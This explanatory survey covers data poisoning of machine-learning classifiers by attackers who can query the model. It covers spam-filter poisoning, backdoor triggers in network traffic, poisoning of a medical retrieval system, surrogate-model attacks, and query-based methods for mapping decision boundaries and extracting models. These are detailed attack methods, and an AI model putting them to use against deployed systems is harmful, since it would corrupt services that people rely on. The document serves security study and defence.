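# Poisoning by an attacker who can query the classifier: what predictions reveal about the decision boundary

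## What are poisoning and query access?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or relabels some of a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the trained model and see its predictions. Many analyses of poisoning assume the attacker can do both, sometimes with no limit on the number of queries, but it is not obvious how much seeing the predictions helps an attacker poison the data.

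A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter is one example, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts a 2008 attack on a spam filter among the first poisoning attacks. A learning algorithm selects the function using a training set of examples with their correct labels. SpamBayes, the spam filter that *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses as its case study, learns by counting words. It gives each word a score, roughly the estimated probability that a message containing that word is spam. To classify a message, it combines the scores of all the message's words into one number and compares that number with two thresholds. The message then gets one of three labels: spam, unsure, or "ham" (legitimate mail).

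The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For SpamBayes, these are the messages whose combined score is at a threshold, so one more suspicious word would change the predicted class. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) had earlier defined the term for a network intrusion detector as the border of the set of events the detector accepts as normal.

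Spam changes, so whoever runs the filter retrains it from time to time on old and new mail. Each retraining produces a new function, usually with a slightly different boundary. Some of the new mail comes from spammers, so a poisoner can try to influence the boundary by sending mail that may be used for training.

### Poisoning and evasion

A spammer can try to get a message past a filter by changing the message, which is evasion, or by changing the filter through its training data, which is poisoning. Swapping a giveaway word for a rarer synonym is evasion. Barreno and colleagues give a toy example of poisoning in which the spammer wants to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some weeks earlier, the spammer sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which sounds like consumer advice. A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two messages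 apart, so if the first one enters the training set as legitimate mail, the pitch inherits its good scores. The attack fails if the campaign starts before the filter has retrained. It also works less well for a message full of words like "Viagra", whose scores are already based on a lot of evidence.

In this example, the pitch is the target, which is the input whose prediction the attacker wants to change, and the consumer advice is a poison point. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes the same distinction, in that the poisoner cannot modify the target and can affect its prediction only through the model. In backdoor attacks, however, the poison points contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and the attacker later adds the same trigger to the inputs they want the model to get wrong. According to NIST, these are the only attacks in the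 literature that need control over both the training data and the test inputs.

Poisoning can also make a filter reject good mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Their "dictionary attack" used emails filled with ordinary words. Once these emails were in the training set, labeled as spam, ordinary words became evidence of spam. The attack required a word list but no queries.

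### Three meanings of "black-box"

Papers usually describe an attacker as white-box, with full knowledge of the system, or black-box, with little or none. Three papers from 2026 show that the term "black-box" is almost useless on its own for describing a poisoning attacker.

In *Diversity Matters* (2026), a "black-box" attacker knows nothing of the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure, but has the entire clean training set, picks the best examples to corrupt, and relabels them. The threat model includes no queries to the victim's model. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which studies models that generate both text and images, uses "black-box" in much the same way, for an attacker who cannot see the parameters but can manipulate the training data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), "black-box" describes the queries that the attacker sends to the deployed model after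 the poisoning to extract private training data.

It is better to ask separately:

- what the attacker knows (the learning algorithm, the features, some or all of the training data, the parameters);
- what the attacker can read, meaning predictions on inputs of the attacker's choice;
- what the attacker can write, meaning examples or labels in the training data.

An attacker can have poisoning access without query access, or the reverse. Someone who uploads pictures to a site from which a company gathers training images can add to the training data without being able to query the classifier. A customer of a prediction service can submit queries but not change the training data. A spammer with a mailbox behind the filter may be able to do both.

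Several taxonomies already make some version of this split. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) treats access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model and feedback from its outputs as separate powers. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) grades access to the training set as none, read, add or modify, and notes that poisoning requires add or modify access. Read access alone is not enough, though it gives the attacker a lot of knowledge.

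NIST lists "training data control" and "query access" as distinct capabilities. It associates query access with black-box evasion, attacks that make a model waste computation, and privacy attacks, but not with poisoning. So an analysis that gives a poisoner unlimited queries assumes a capability that the standard definition of the attack does not require. Query access may still be useful to a poisoner if it helps them pick a better target or better poison points.

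### The Barreno taxonomy

Most later classifications are based on that of Barreno and colleagues, which sorts attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits the classifier without changing its training. The second is the kind of damage. Integrity attacks get harmful inputs accepted (false negatives), while availability attacks get so many good inputs rejected (false positives) that the system becomes unusable. Combining these two axes gives four cases, each with a spam example.

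| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless mail that shares its words with a coming spam campaign | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| **Exploratory** | Reword or obfuscate the spam until it passes | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam run, so that bounces and angry replies flood the inbox |

The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted to indiscriminate. A spammer who must deliver one particular pitch is at the targeted end, while one who needs any of fifty variants to pass is closer to the indiscriminate end and has an easier job. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) later added another kind of damage, loss of privacy, in which an attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information.

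In this taxonomy, poisoning is a causative attack. The taxonomy sorts attacks by what they affect, not by what the attacker sees, so "exploratory" does not mean "uses queries". An exploratory attacker may work entirely offline, from prior knowledge, and a causative attacker can also send queries. Poisoning with query access therefore has no cell of its own in the table, and we have to look at the order of moves to identify it.

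### The causative game

Barreno and colleagues write the causative attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. It runs as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures: $A_T$, which shapes the training data, and $A_E$, which shapes the inputs that the finished classifier will meet.
3. $A_T$ determines the training distribution $P_T$, and a training set $X$ comes from that distribution.
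4. Training produces the classifier $f = H(X)$.
5. $A_E$, using some information about $X$ and $f$, determines the evaluation distribution $P_E$, and a set of inputs $E$ comes from it.
6. The players settle the total cost, $\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y)$, which depends on each input $x$, the classifier's prediction $f(x)$ and the true label $y$.

In the watch example, $A_T$ is the plan to send out consumer advice, $f$ is the filter after retraining, and $A_E$ is the plan to send the real pitch. The cost to the defender grows with every pitch that reaches an inbox. Depending on the setting, the attacker's influence through $A_T$ ranges from complete control over a fraction of the training examples to a slight bias in how the data are generated. The exploratory game is the same but without $A_T$.

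Queries come in at step 5. The procedure $A_E$ may know $f$ completely, or partly, or it may find things out as it goes by submitting inputs and collecting labels. An attack that does this is a probing attack. But step 5 comes after step 3. By the time there is a classifier to query, the poison is already in the training set, and what the attacker learns from the answers can only improve the inputs sent afterwards. In a single round of the game, then, queries to $f$ cannot guide the poison that went into $f$. (The paper's table of notation does define $A_T$, like $A_E$, as a procedure that takes a dataset and a classifier. In the one-shot game it has no classifier to take.)

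In the iterated version, the game repeats, both players try to minimise their accumulated cost, and each has access to all the information from earlier rounds. This removes the obstacle, because $A_T$ in the second round can depend on what the attacker learned about the first round's classifier. Huang and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that an adaptive training-data procedure is unnecessary with a single batch of training, but may become necessary once the data shift over time and the defender retrains.

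Read literally, though, "all the information from earlier rounds" includes the entire previous training set and the previous classifier itself. An attacker with query access has only the classifier's answers at the points they queried.

### Query, poison, retrain, query again

The attacker first queries the current model, then adds poison to the next model's training data, waits for the defender to retrain, and queries the new model to see what effect the poison had.

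In the first step, the attacker queries the current filter, $f_1$, but the attack's success depends on how the retrained filter, $f_2$, classifies the target. The two filters can differ because of the poison, ordinary mail that arrived in the meantime, and any change the defender made to the training procedure. The attacker controls only the poison. If the new training set is mostly the old one, $f_1$ should be a fair guide to $f_2$. Otherwise, the boundary the attacker mapped through queries will move when the filter is retrained.

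A case involving the email security company Proofpoint shows how fast a decision boundary can move. *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, records that Proofpoint's product wrote spam scores into email headers, and that anyone who collected enough of them could build a copy of the scoring model. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but rated the severity as low. It said that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that a newer engine, which most customers also ran, adjusted its model in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The concern in this case was evasion, but an outdated copy would also be a problem for a poisoner, who has to wait for the model to be retrained, while an evader would rather act before then.

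In the last step, the attacker can see whether the target's label flipped after retraining, but not whether the poison or the month's ordinary mail caused the change. Finding out would require a second model trained on the same data without the poison, which only the defender could produce.

A query can also poison the classifier, because many live filters train on all the mail they get, including an attacker's test messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* mentions similar attacks on network traffic classifiers, in which traffic that evades detection is added to the training data as legitimate and makes the next attempt harder to detect. It classifies these attacks as evasion, on the grounds that the poisoning is usually a by-product.

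### What a query returns

A query returns at least a hard label, which is only the predicted class. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box evasion attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a face recognition lock that reports only match or mismatch. Many commercial services return the top few classes, each with a confidence score, a number for how strongly the model favours that class. The most detailed output of this type is a score for every class. Some systems also explain their predictions, for instance by showing which parts of the input mattered most. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on medical AI, treats access to explanations as a separate capability that can strengthen other attacks.

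Attack methods do not always make use of more detailed predictions, even though the extra detail should make an attacker stronger. Suya and colleagues compared evasion attacks that could see the top class's score with one that used only hard labels. With 100,000 queries allowed, the hard-label attack usually did better. They attributed this to how little research had been done on attacks that see only the top score, a setting between seeing every class's score and seeing only the label.

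Even when a classifier is not offered as a prediction service, an attacker may learn its decisions indirectly. A spammer can find out whether a message was delivered from a non-delivery report, an error code sent by the receiving mail server, or a "web bug", a remote image that loads when somebody opens the message. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) observed that an attack that relies on feedback fails trivially once the feedback stops. Barreno and colleagues also recommend closing these feedback channels, but consider it impossible to close them all.

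### What "unlimited" leaves out

Unlimited query access means that the attacker can send any inputs, in any number, and see every prediction. This assumption is useful as a worst case, but it leaves out four practical limits.

Real attackers face several limits on their queries. Services cap the rate of requests, so a number of queries that looks modest in theory may be out of reach in practice. Huang and colleagues point out that a text filter can have hundreds of thousands of words as features, so even one query per word is too many for a real spammer. In theory, an attacker can query any point in the feature space, but a spammer has to write an email that the filter will turn into that point, and for some points no such email exists. Many services also charge for each prediction.

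The fourth limit is that the defender may detect the probing. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested that a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary could reveal the attacker, and a defender who notices may start returning false answers.

An attacker can have nearly ideal query access. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the model's parameters but lets the attacker query it as often as they like. To poison the model, the attacker would still need a separate way into the training data.

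## What do analyses of poisoning assume the attacker knows?

The attacker with the enclave can query the model freely but cannot touch its training data. Poisoning research usually assumes instead that the attacker can write to the training data. Analyses differ in what else they assume the attacker knows, from everything about the data and the learning algorithm to almost nothing about either. An attacker who studies the victim through its predictions falls between these extremes, and analyses assume this kind of attacker less often than one might expect.

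### Full knowledge

An attacker who knows everything can work out the effect of any poison before sending it. Researchers usually write this attacker's task as a two-level (or "bilevel") optimisation, in which one problem sits inside another. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, use essentially this form:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; A(D_{\text{target}}, w^\star) \quad \text{such that} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

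The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The defender picks the parameters $w^\star$ that minimize the loss $L$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $w$ fits the clean training set $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poison points $D_p$ combined. In the outer problem, the attacker picks poison points from $\Phi$, the set of points they can insert, to maximize $A$. $A$ measures the attacker's success on $D_{\text{target}}$, which can be a single input or, if the aim is general damage, a sample of ordinary inputs.

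The poison affects $A$ only by changing $w^\star$, which makes the problem hard. To improve a poison point $x_p$ in small steps, the attacker needs to know how $A$ changes as the point moves. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, derive this for models whose training problem is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima:

$$\nabla_{x_p} A = -\,(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w L)\,(\nabla_w^2 L)^{-1}\,\nabla_w A$$

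The rightmost term, $\nabla_w A$, is how the attacker's success changes with the model's parameters. The middle term reflects how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. The leftmost term, $\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w L$, is how the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes when the poison point moves.

The attacker chooses $A$ and $D_{\text{target}}$, and knows $\Phi$ from their own write access. Predictions on the target show whether the current model already misclassifies it. But they do not supply $D_{\text{tr}}$ or $L$, and they cannot supply the parameters of a model the defender has not trained yet.

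Suppose a classifier has one feature and puts its decision boundary halfway between the two class averages, 2 and 8. With enough queries, an attacker can find the boundary at 5. The attacker then adds one poison point with the value 30 to the class that averages 8. If that class had 10 examples, its average rises to 10 and the boundary moves to 6. If it had 1,000 examples, the boundary moves only to about 5.01. Both classifiers made the same predictions before the poisoning, so the attacker could not have told them apart by querying.

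Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, and describe this as a worst case. They still call it "limited knowledge" because the attacker does not know which defence the victim uses. To get past that defence, the attacker maximises a weighted combination of damage and stealth, where stealth depends on how the poison compares with a model trained on clean data.

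The attack was tested on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, against three defences that discard training points that fit badly or give them less weight. When the attack put most weight on stealth, most of the defences made the model's error worse than having no defence. The poison looked like ordinary data, and in one synthetic example a defence called TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the poison. However, less conspicuous poison does less damage to an undefended model.

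These models predict numbers, not classes, so they have no decision boundary. But the formulation also applies to classifiers, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses it for logistic regression, one of the most common. Some work on provable defences, such as *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), also assumes a white-box attacker.

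### Substitute data and a surrogate model

An attacker who cannot get the victim's training data may be able to collect similar data. They can then train a surrogate model on it, design poison that works against the surrogate, and hope the poison transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. Jagielski and colleagues call this attacker "black-box", although the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm.

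Their attack on linear regression works as follows.

1. The attacker copies some of the substitute examples and changes their values, for instance by giving a cheap house the highest possible price.
2. The attacker trains the surrogate on the substitute data plus these first poison points.
3. Using the gradient above, the attacker moves each poison point in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error, and retrains.
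4. The attacker repeats the third step until the error stops rising, then inserts the points into the victim's training data.

The study used three datasets, covering loan interest rates, house prices and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Under one type of regression, an attacker who had the real training data and controlled 20% of the final training set changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139%.

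Substitute data usually worked about as well as the real data. On the warfarin and loan datasets, the victim's error after the transferred attack was 1.03 to 1.30 times its error after the full-knowledge attack. On the house price dataset, that ratio was 1.78 for one type of regression and 0.48 for another. Extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker, so the ratios above 1 suggest that the full-knowledge attack was not finding the best possible poison, a common problem with this kind of step-by-step search. The attack therefore did not depend much on having the exact training set, but the comparison doesn't show how much an ideal attacker would lose without it.

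The attacker trains this surrogate on data they collected, so they send no queries. An attacker without labelled data could instead use the victim's predictions as labels.

### Queries to the victim

Jagielski and colleagues also describe a much simpler attack, StatP, that does query the victim. The attacker needs estimates of the training data's mean and covariance, but not the data themselves or the learning algorithm. They draw random points with those statistics and move each feature to its minimum or maximum. They then query the model at each point and label the point with the lowest or highest allowed value, whichever is further from the prediction. For example, if the model predicts a low price, the poison point gets the highest price allowed.

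StatP queries the model only to find out which wrong answer would have the largest error. It was usually less damaging than the optimised attack, though it did about as well in two cases and 11% better in another. It was also far faster, generating the poison for the house price data in about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took more than five minutes.

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that separate malicious network traffic from benign traffic. The attacker can query the classifier but cannot see its parameters. They can add traffic that ends up in the training data, but cannot choose its label. They also have a small set of labelled traffic similar to the victim's, so "query-only" describes only their access to the model.

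The attack is a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern of connections that makes malicious traffic pass as benign. The attacker queries the classifier to decide which features to use in the pattern, such as the number of packets sent or the number of connections of a certain type. They use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, and pick the eight most important. They then look in their own malicious traffic for a run of real connections with high values on those features, and add that run to benign traffic.

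SHAP can require many queries, which cost money and may expose the attacker. Severi and colleagues therefore tried replacing it with a decision tree, a simple model that classifies by checking one feature at a time. The attacker trains the tree on their own labelled data and sees which features best separate the classes. Severi and colleagues tested two standard ways of scoring the features, entropy and the Gini index, neither of which needs any access to the victim.

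The replacements did at least as well on average. In the main experiment, which used traffic from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), the entropy score worked best against both types of classifier tested. Against one of them, poisoning 0.1% of the training points gave success rates of up to 70%, and poisoning 1% using entropy raised this to 95%. SHAP did well in some other tasks, particularly telling one application's traffic from another's. Choosing features at random did worse overall, though it sometimes picked useful ones.

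In this study, a modest amount of labelled data made the queries unnecessary. But Severi and colleagues used the queries only to rank features, not to find the decision boundary or check how close a particular target was to it. The study therefore doesn't show whether queries would help with those tasks.

The substitute, a decision tree trained on the attacker's own data, also works before the victim has trained its first model. An attacker can rank features with SHAP only if there is already a model to query, as there is when the defender periodically retrains a classifier.

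### Blind attackers

Beatson, Wang and Liu, in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016), asked what an attacker can do without seeing the training data, the learning algorithm or the resulting model. They observed that earlier work on single-round attacks usually assumed the attacker knows the algorithm and either the training data or its distribution. Work on repeated attacks usually assumed the attacker can query the learner to estimate its current model in each round. Neither assumption is realistic for an attacker who gets no feedback.

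They model the poisoned training data as a mixture:

$$p(z) = \alpha f_\theta(z) + (1-\alpha)\, g_\phi(z)$$

Each training example $z$ is genuine with probability $\alpha$ and malicious with probability $1-\alpha$. Genuine examples come from the distribution $f_\theta$, whose parameter $\theta$ the learner is trying to estimate. Malicious examples come from $g_\phi$, which the attacker chooses. The attacker knows which family of distributions $f_\theta$ belongs to, but doesn't know $\theta$. For example, they might know that some quantity follows a bell curve without knowing where its centre is.

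Beatson and colleagues prove lower bounds on the worst-case error of any learner. They express the damage from poisoning as a drop in the effective sample size, roughly the number of clean examples that would be as informative as the poisoned data.

In the uniform attack, the attacker spreads malicious examples evenly over all possible values. If the space of possible values has volume 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples are genuine, $n$ training examples are at most about as informative as $n\alpha^2/(1-\alpha)$ clean ones, even if the learner knows how the malicious examples are distributed. For example, if 80% of 10,000 examples are malicious, the 2,000 genuine examples give an effective sample size of at most about 500. This bound is below the number of genuine examples only if more than half of the data are malicious. Otherwise, the proof establishes no loss beyond that from diluting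 the data.

The mimic attack is stronger. The attacker draws malicious examples from a distribution in the same family as the genuine data, and the learner does not know which one the attacker picked. For $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 3/4, the effective sample size falls to about $n(2\alpha-1)^2/(1-\alpha)$. If 40% of 10,000 examples are malicious, the effective sample size is about 1,000, even though 6,000 examples are genuine. At 50% it is zero, because the mixture looks the same whichever half is genuine.

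These guarantees apply to large amounts of poison. When malicious examples make up less than a quarter of the data, the bound for the mimic attack doesn't show any damage. The dictionary attack made SpamBayes useless by poisoning 1% of its training messages, but it exploited how the filter scores individual words. The blind attacks also do only general damage. An attacker who wants one particular email to get through needs to know something about how the classifier treats that email, or at least about its training data.

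Beatson and colleagues suggest a more sympathetic use for the method. Someone who does not want an online service to work out their income or medical history could feed it false data without knowing anything about its models.

### Changing one kind of knowledge at a time

The studies so far differ in their data, models and goals as well as in what the attacker knows, so comparing their results doesn't show which knowledge matters most. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tested this more directly. Their FAIL framework describes an attacker along four dimensions:

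- features: which of the classifier's features the attacker knows;
- algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm;
- instances: which training examples the attacker has;
- leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Query access is not one of the four. Suciu and colleagues mention a limit on queries only as a constraint on evasion attacks.

StingRay is a poisoning attack that tries to make the victim misclassify one chosen target. It starts from examples that are similar to the target but belong to the class the attacker wants. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, for instance, the attacker takes similar benign apps and adds a few of the malicious app's features, such as a request for permission to edit contacts. The attacker trains a surrogate model with these modified examples and keeps adding more until the surrogate misclassifies the target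 or the attacker reaches a limit. StingRay does not query the victim.

The attacker does not control the labels either, so the altered apps have to look benign to whoever labels the training data. The malware detector's labels come from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. To show that the attack was feasible, Suciu and colleagues built thousands of altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. Among those based on apps that VirusTotal still considered benign, 89% got a benign label. Their simulated attacker doesn't check labels in advance, but a real attacker could, and would find it useful to query the labelling service for this instead of the victim.

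The experiments tested the attack on 100 targets for an image classifier and 1,717 targets for Drebin, an Android malware detector. Each experiment restricted the attacker in one way. The attacker prepared poison using a surrogate, and the victim was then trained on the poisoned data. The table gives the share of attacks that worked on the victim, assuming the attacker launches only those that worked on the surrogate.

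| Restriction on the attacker | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| Some features unknown | 63% (39% unknown); 71% (66% unknown) | 12% (40% unknown); 3% (80% unknown) |
| Algorithm partly unknown | 65% and 67% (surrogate is a smaller network) | 33% (different training method); 35% (unknown settings) |
| Only part of the training set | 68% (has 70% of it) | 27% (has 10% of it) |
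| Other data from the same distribution | 62% and 69% (plus 80% of the training set) | 21% and 29% (none of the training set) |
| Can change only some features | 70% to 78% | 32% |

None of the restrictions made much difference for the image classifier. With only 100 targets, chance could easily move a success rate by five percentage points, so the order of the rates means little.

The malware detector was much more sensitive, especially to hidden features. An attacker who knew 20% of the features succeeded 79% of the time on their own surrogate but only 3% on the victim. The surrogate copied the victim so poorly that its results were almost meaningless. The attacker could discover the failure by querying the retrained victim, but only after using up the poison.

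Leverage also limited attackers who knew everything about two other systems, and querying could not have given them more features to change. One system predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. The attacker could post tweets but could not change the official vulnerability records, and succeeded 6% of the time. The other system predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attack on it succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario, but 5% when the attacker could influence fewer features.

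### Why surrogates are more common than queries

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning attacks and defences. They divide black-box attacks into transfer attacks, which use a surrogate model, and query attacks, which use the victim's predictions to refine the attack. They found that most black-box poisoning up to that point had relied on transfer.

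Analyses of poisoning probably assume the attacker has a surrogate model largely because of retraining. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that solving the two-level optimization problem means retraining the model for every candidate poison point. An attacker with a surrogate can do this on their own computer, but one who relies on the victim's answers has to wait for the victim to retrain each time. If the victim retrains once a month, 100 attempts take more than eight years.

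Recent work still relies heavily on attacker knowledge that does not come from queries. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a way to clean poisoned training data and tests it on several established attacks. In one, the attacker knows the pretrained network that the victim will build on. In another, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure but not its parameters. In a third, called Narcissus, the attacker trains a surrogate on a public dataset plus examples of the class they want to imitate.

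*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. It reports that targeted attacks become much less effective when the attacker has only a surrogate model. Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks transferred well, but their attacker only had to raise the average error of a linear model. Small differences between the surrogate and the victim are more likely to spoil an attack that has to make a neural network misclassify one particular input.

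Some threat models include poisoners who use feedback. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to AI systems, has separate entries for "interactive" targeted poisoning, in which the attacker sees labels or scores while the victim is training or in use. These entries describe possible attacks and are not evidence that the attacks work.

Feedback may be more practical when poison takes effect without retraining. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) attacks systems that look up medical images and text in a database before answering, so the attacker only has to add entries to the database. The method needs no gradients and improves each entry by making small changes and comparing the results. It runs 500 rounds for each of 40 groups of entries, which takes about three hours on one machine. In one test without defences, a poisoned entry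 was among the top five results for 76% of searches. The attacker refines the entries offline, though, so this is not a clear case of learning from a live victim's predictions.

The main attacks in this section compare as follows.

| Study | What the attacker knows | Read access to the victim | Write access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Training data, features, model and objective, but not the defence | Not needed | Adds points with any features and values within set limits | Most defences did more harm than good against the stealthiest poison |
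| Jagielski and colleagues, optimised attack | Features, algorithm and substitute data | None | Adds up to 20% of the training set | Usually about as damaging as with the real data |
| Jagielski and colleagues, StatP | Averages and covariances of the training data | Predictions at the poison points | Adds up to 20% of the training set | Usually less damaging, but much faster |
| Severi and colleagues | A small set of similar labelled data | Predictions, used to rank features | Adds traffic but cannot choose labels | Rankings made without queries did as well or better on average |
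| Beatson and colleagues | Only the family of distributions | None | Controls a fixed share of the data | Proven general damage, but only with a large share of poison |
| Suciu and colleagues | Varied one dimension at a time | None | Adds a small number of examples but cannot choose labels | 62% to 78% success on images; 3% to 50% on malware |

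## How can predictions alone locate the decision boundary?

An attacker who sees only predicted classes can locate the decision boundary, though none of the attackers described so far used queries to do so. For a linear classifier with continuous features, about 15 queries per feature are enough to find the whole boundary. For a neural network, finding the boundary near one input takes fairly few queries, but mapping the rest is much harder.

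### Binary search

The attacker starts with two inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. The prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so the attacker queries the midpoint. If the midpoint gets the same label as the first input, the line crosses the boundary in the second half. Otherwise, it crosses in the first half. The attacker then queries the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds only one of the crossings.

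A spammer usually already has a starting pair, one message that the filter blocked and one that it delivered. An attacker with only one input can make larger and larger random changes to it until the label flips, and then search between the last input that kept the original label and the first that did not. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) uses this method on tabular data.

### The Lowd and Meek algorithm

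A single crossing does not show which way the boundary runs from there. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) solved this problem for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the positive class if the total exceeds a threshold. Its boundary is flat, forming a straight line with two features and a plane with three. Doubling all the weights and the threshold changes no predictions, so the attacker only needs the weights relative to one another.

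The algorithm starts from one positive and one negative input.

1. Find a "sign witness", a pair of inputs that differ in only one feature but get different labels. The attacker changes the positive input's features one at a time to match the negative input. When the label flips, the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change shows whether the weight is positive or negative. This takes at most one query per feature.
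2. Run a binary search on that feature, keeping the others fixed, to find a negative input just short of the boundary.
3. Move the same feature one unit away from the boundary. If the attacker sets the size of this feature's weight to 1, the input's total is now almost exactly 1 below the threshold.
4. From this point, run a line search on each of the other features. The attacker first tries a very large change in both directions. If neither flips the label, the feature's weight is negligible. Otherwise, the attacker makes larger and larger changes in the direction that works until the label flips, then uses binary search to find the exact change needed. If a feature must rise by $t$ to make up the shortfall of 1, its weight is $1/t$.

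Suppose the hidden rule is that an input $(a, b)$ is positive when $2a + b$ exceeds 4. The attacker knows that (1, 1) is negative and (3, 1) is positive. These inputs differ only in $a$, so they are already a sign witness. The attacker queries the midpoint, (2, 1), which is positive, and then the next midpoint, (1.5, 1), which is negative. After ten halvings, the attacker knows the crossing is between $a = 1.5$ and $a = 1.502$.

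The attacker then steps back to (0.5, 1) and raises $b$. Raising it by 1 does not flip the label, and neither does raising it by 2, which lands exactly on the boundary, but raising it by 4 does. Ten more halvings show that the required rise is between 2 and 2.002. Raising $b$ by 2 therefore has the same effect as raising $a$ by 1, so $b$ has half the weight of $a$. Since the boundary passes through (1.5, 1), its equation is $a + b/2 = 2$, or equivalently $2a + b = 4$.

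The search on $b$ took 13 queries, or 15 including the two very large changes. With 1,000 features, the attacker would need about 15,000 queries for the line searches and up to 1,000 more to find the sign witness. Making the answer ten times more precise would add three or four queries per feature. A grid with only ten values per feature would have $10^{1000}$ points.

Lowd and Meek prove that the algorithm finds every weight to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ using a polynomial number of queries, provided the attacker knows a lower bound on the ratio between any two non-zero weights. That is, the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, measured by the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the weights and the starting inputs.

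The algorithm needs features that can take any value, but a word is either present in an email or absent. With such features, even finding out whether a particular one can ever affect the label may be computationally intractable. Lowd and Meek therefore used a different algorithm for their spam experiments, with the more modest goal of getting one spam message past the filter in as few word changes as possible.

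The simulated spammer sent test messages to an account behind the filter. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took 25,000 queries against one type of filter and 10,000 against another. With 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the successful attacks needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. But 16% of attacks on the first filter and 28% on the second failed at the start, because swapping words between the two starting messages never produced a sign witness.

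### What a confidence score adds

A label only shows which side of the boundary an input is on, while a confidence score can also show how far away the boundary is. In logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

where $w$ contains the weights, $x$ is the input and $\beta$ is a constant. The attacker can reverse this formula, because $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals $w\cdot x+\beta$. Each query then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant.

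If the hidden classifier in the example returned scores of this kind, with $w\cdot x+\beta = 2a+b-4$, the attacker could query (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores would be about 0.018, 0.119 and 0.047, which convert to −4, −2 and −3. The constant is therefore −4, the weight of $a$ is 2 and the weight of $b$ is 1. This takes three queries instead of about 25. With 1,000 features, it takes 1,001 queries instead of about 16,000, as long as the service returns enough decimal places.

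In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied this method to models they had trained on Amazon's machine learning service. They used 650 queries to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits in 70 seconds, at a cost of seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input tested. When they simulated linear classifiers that returned only labels, the Lowd and Meek algorithm could still extract the models, but it needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as solving equations from scores.

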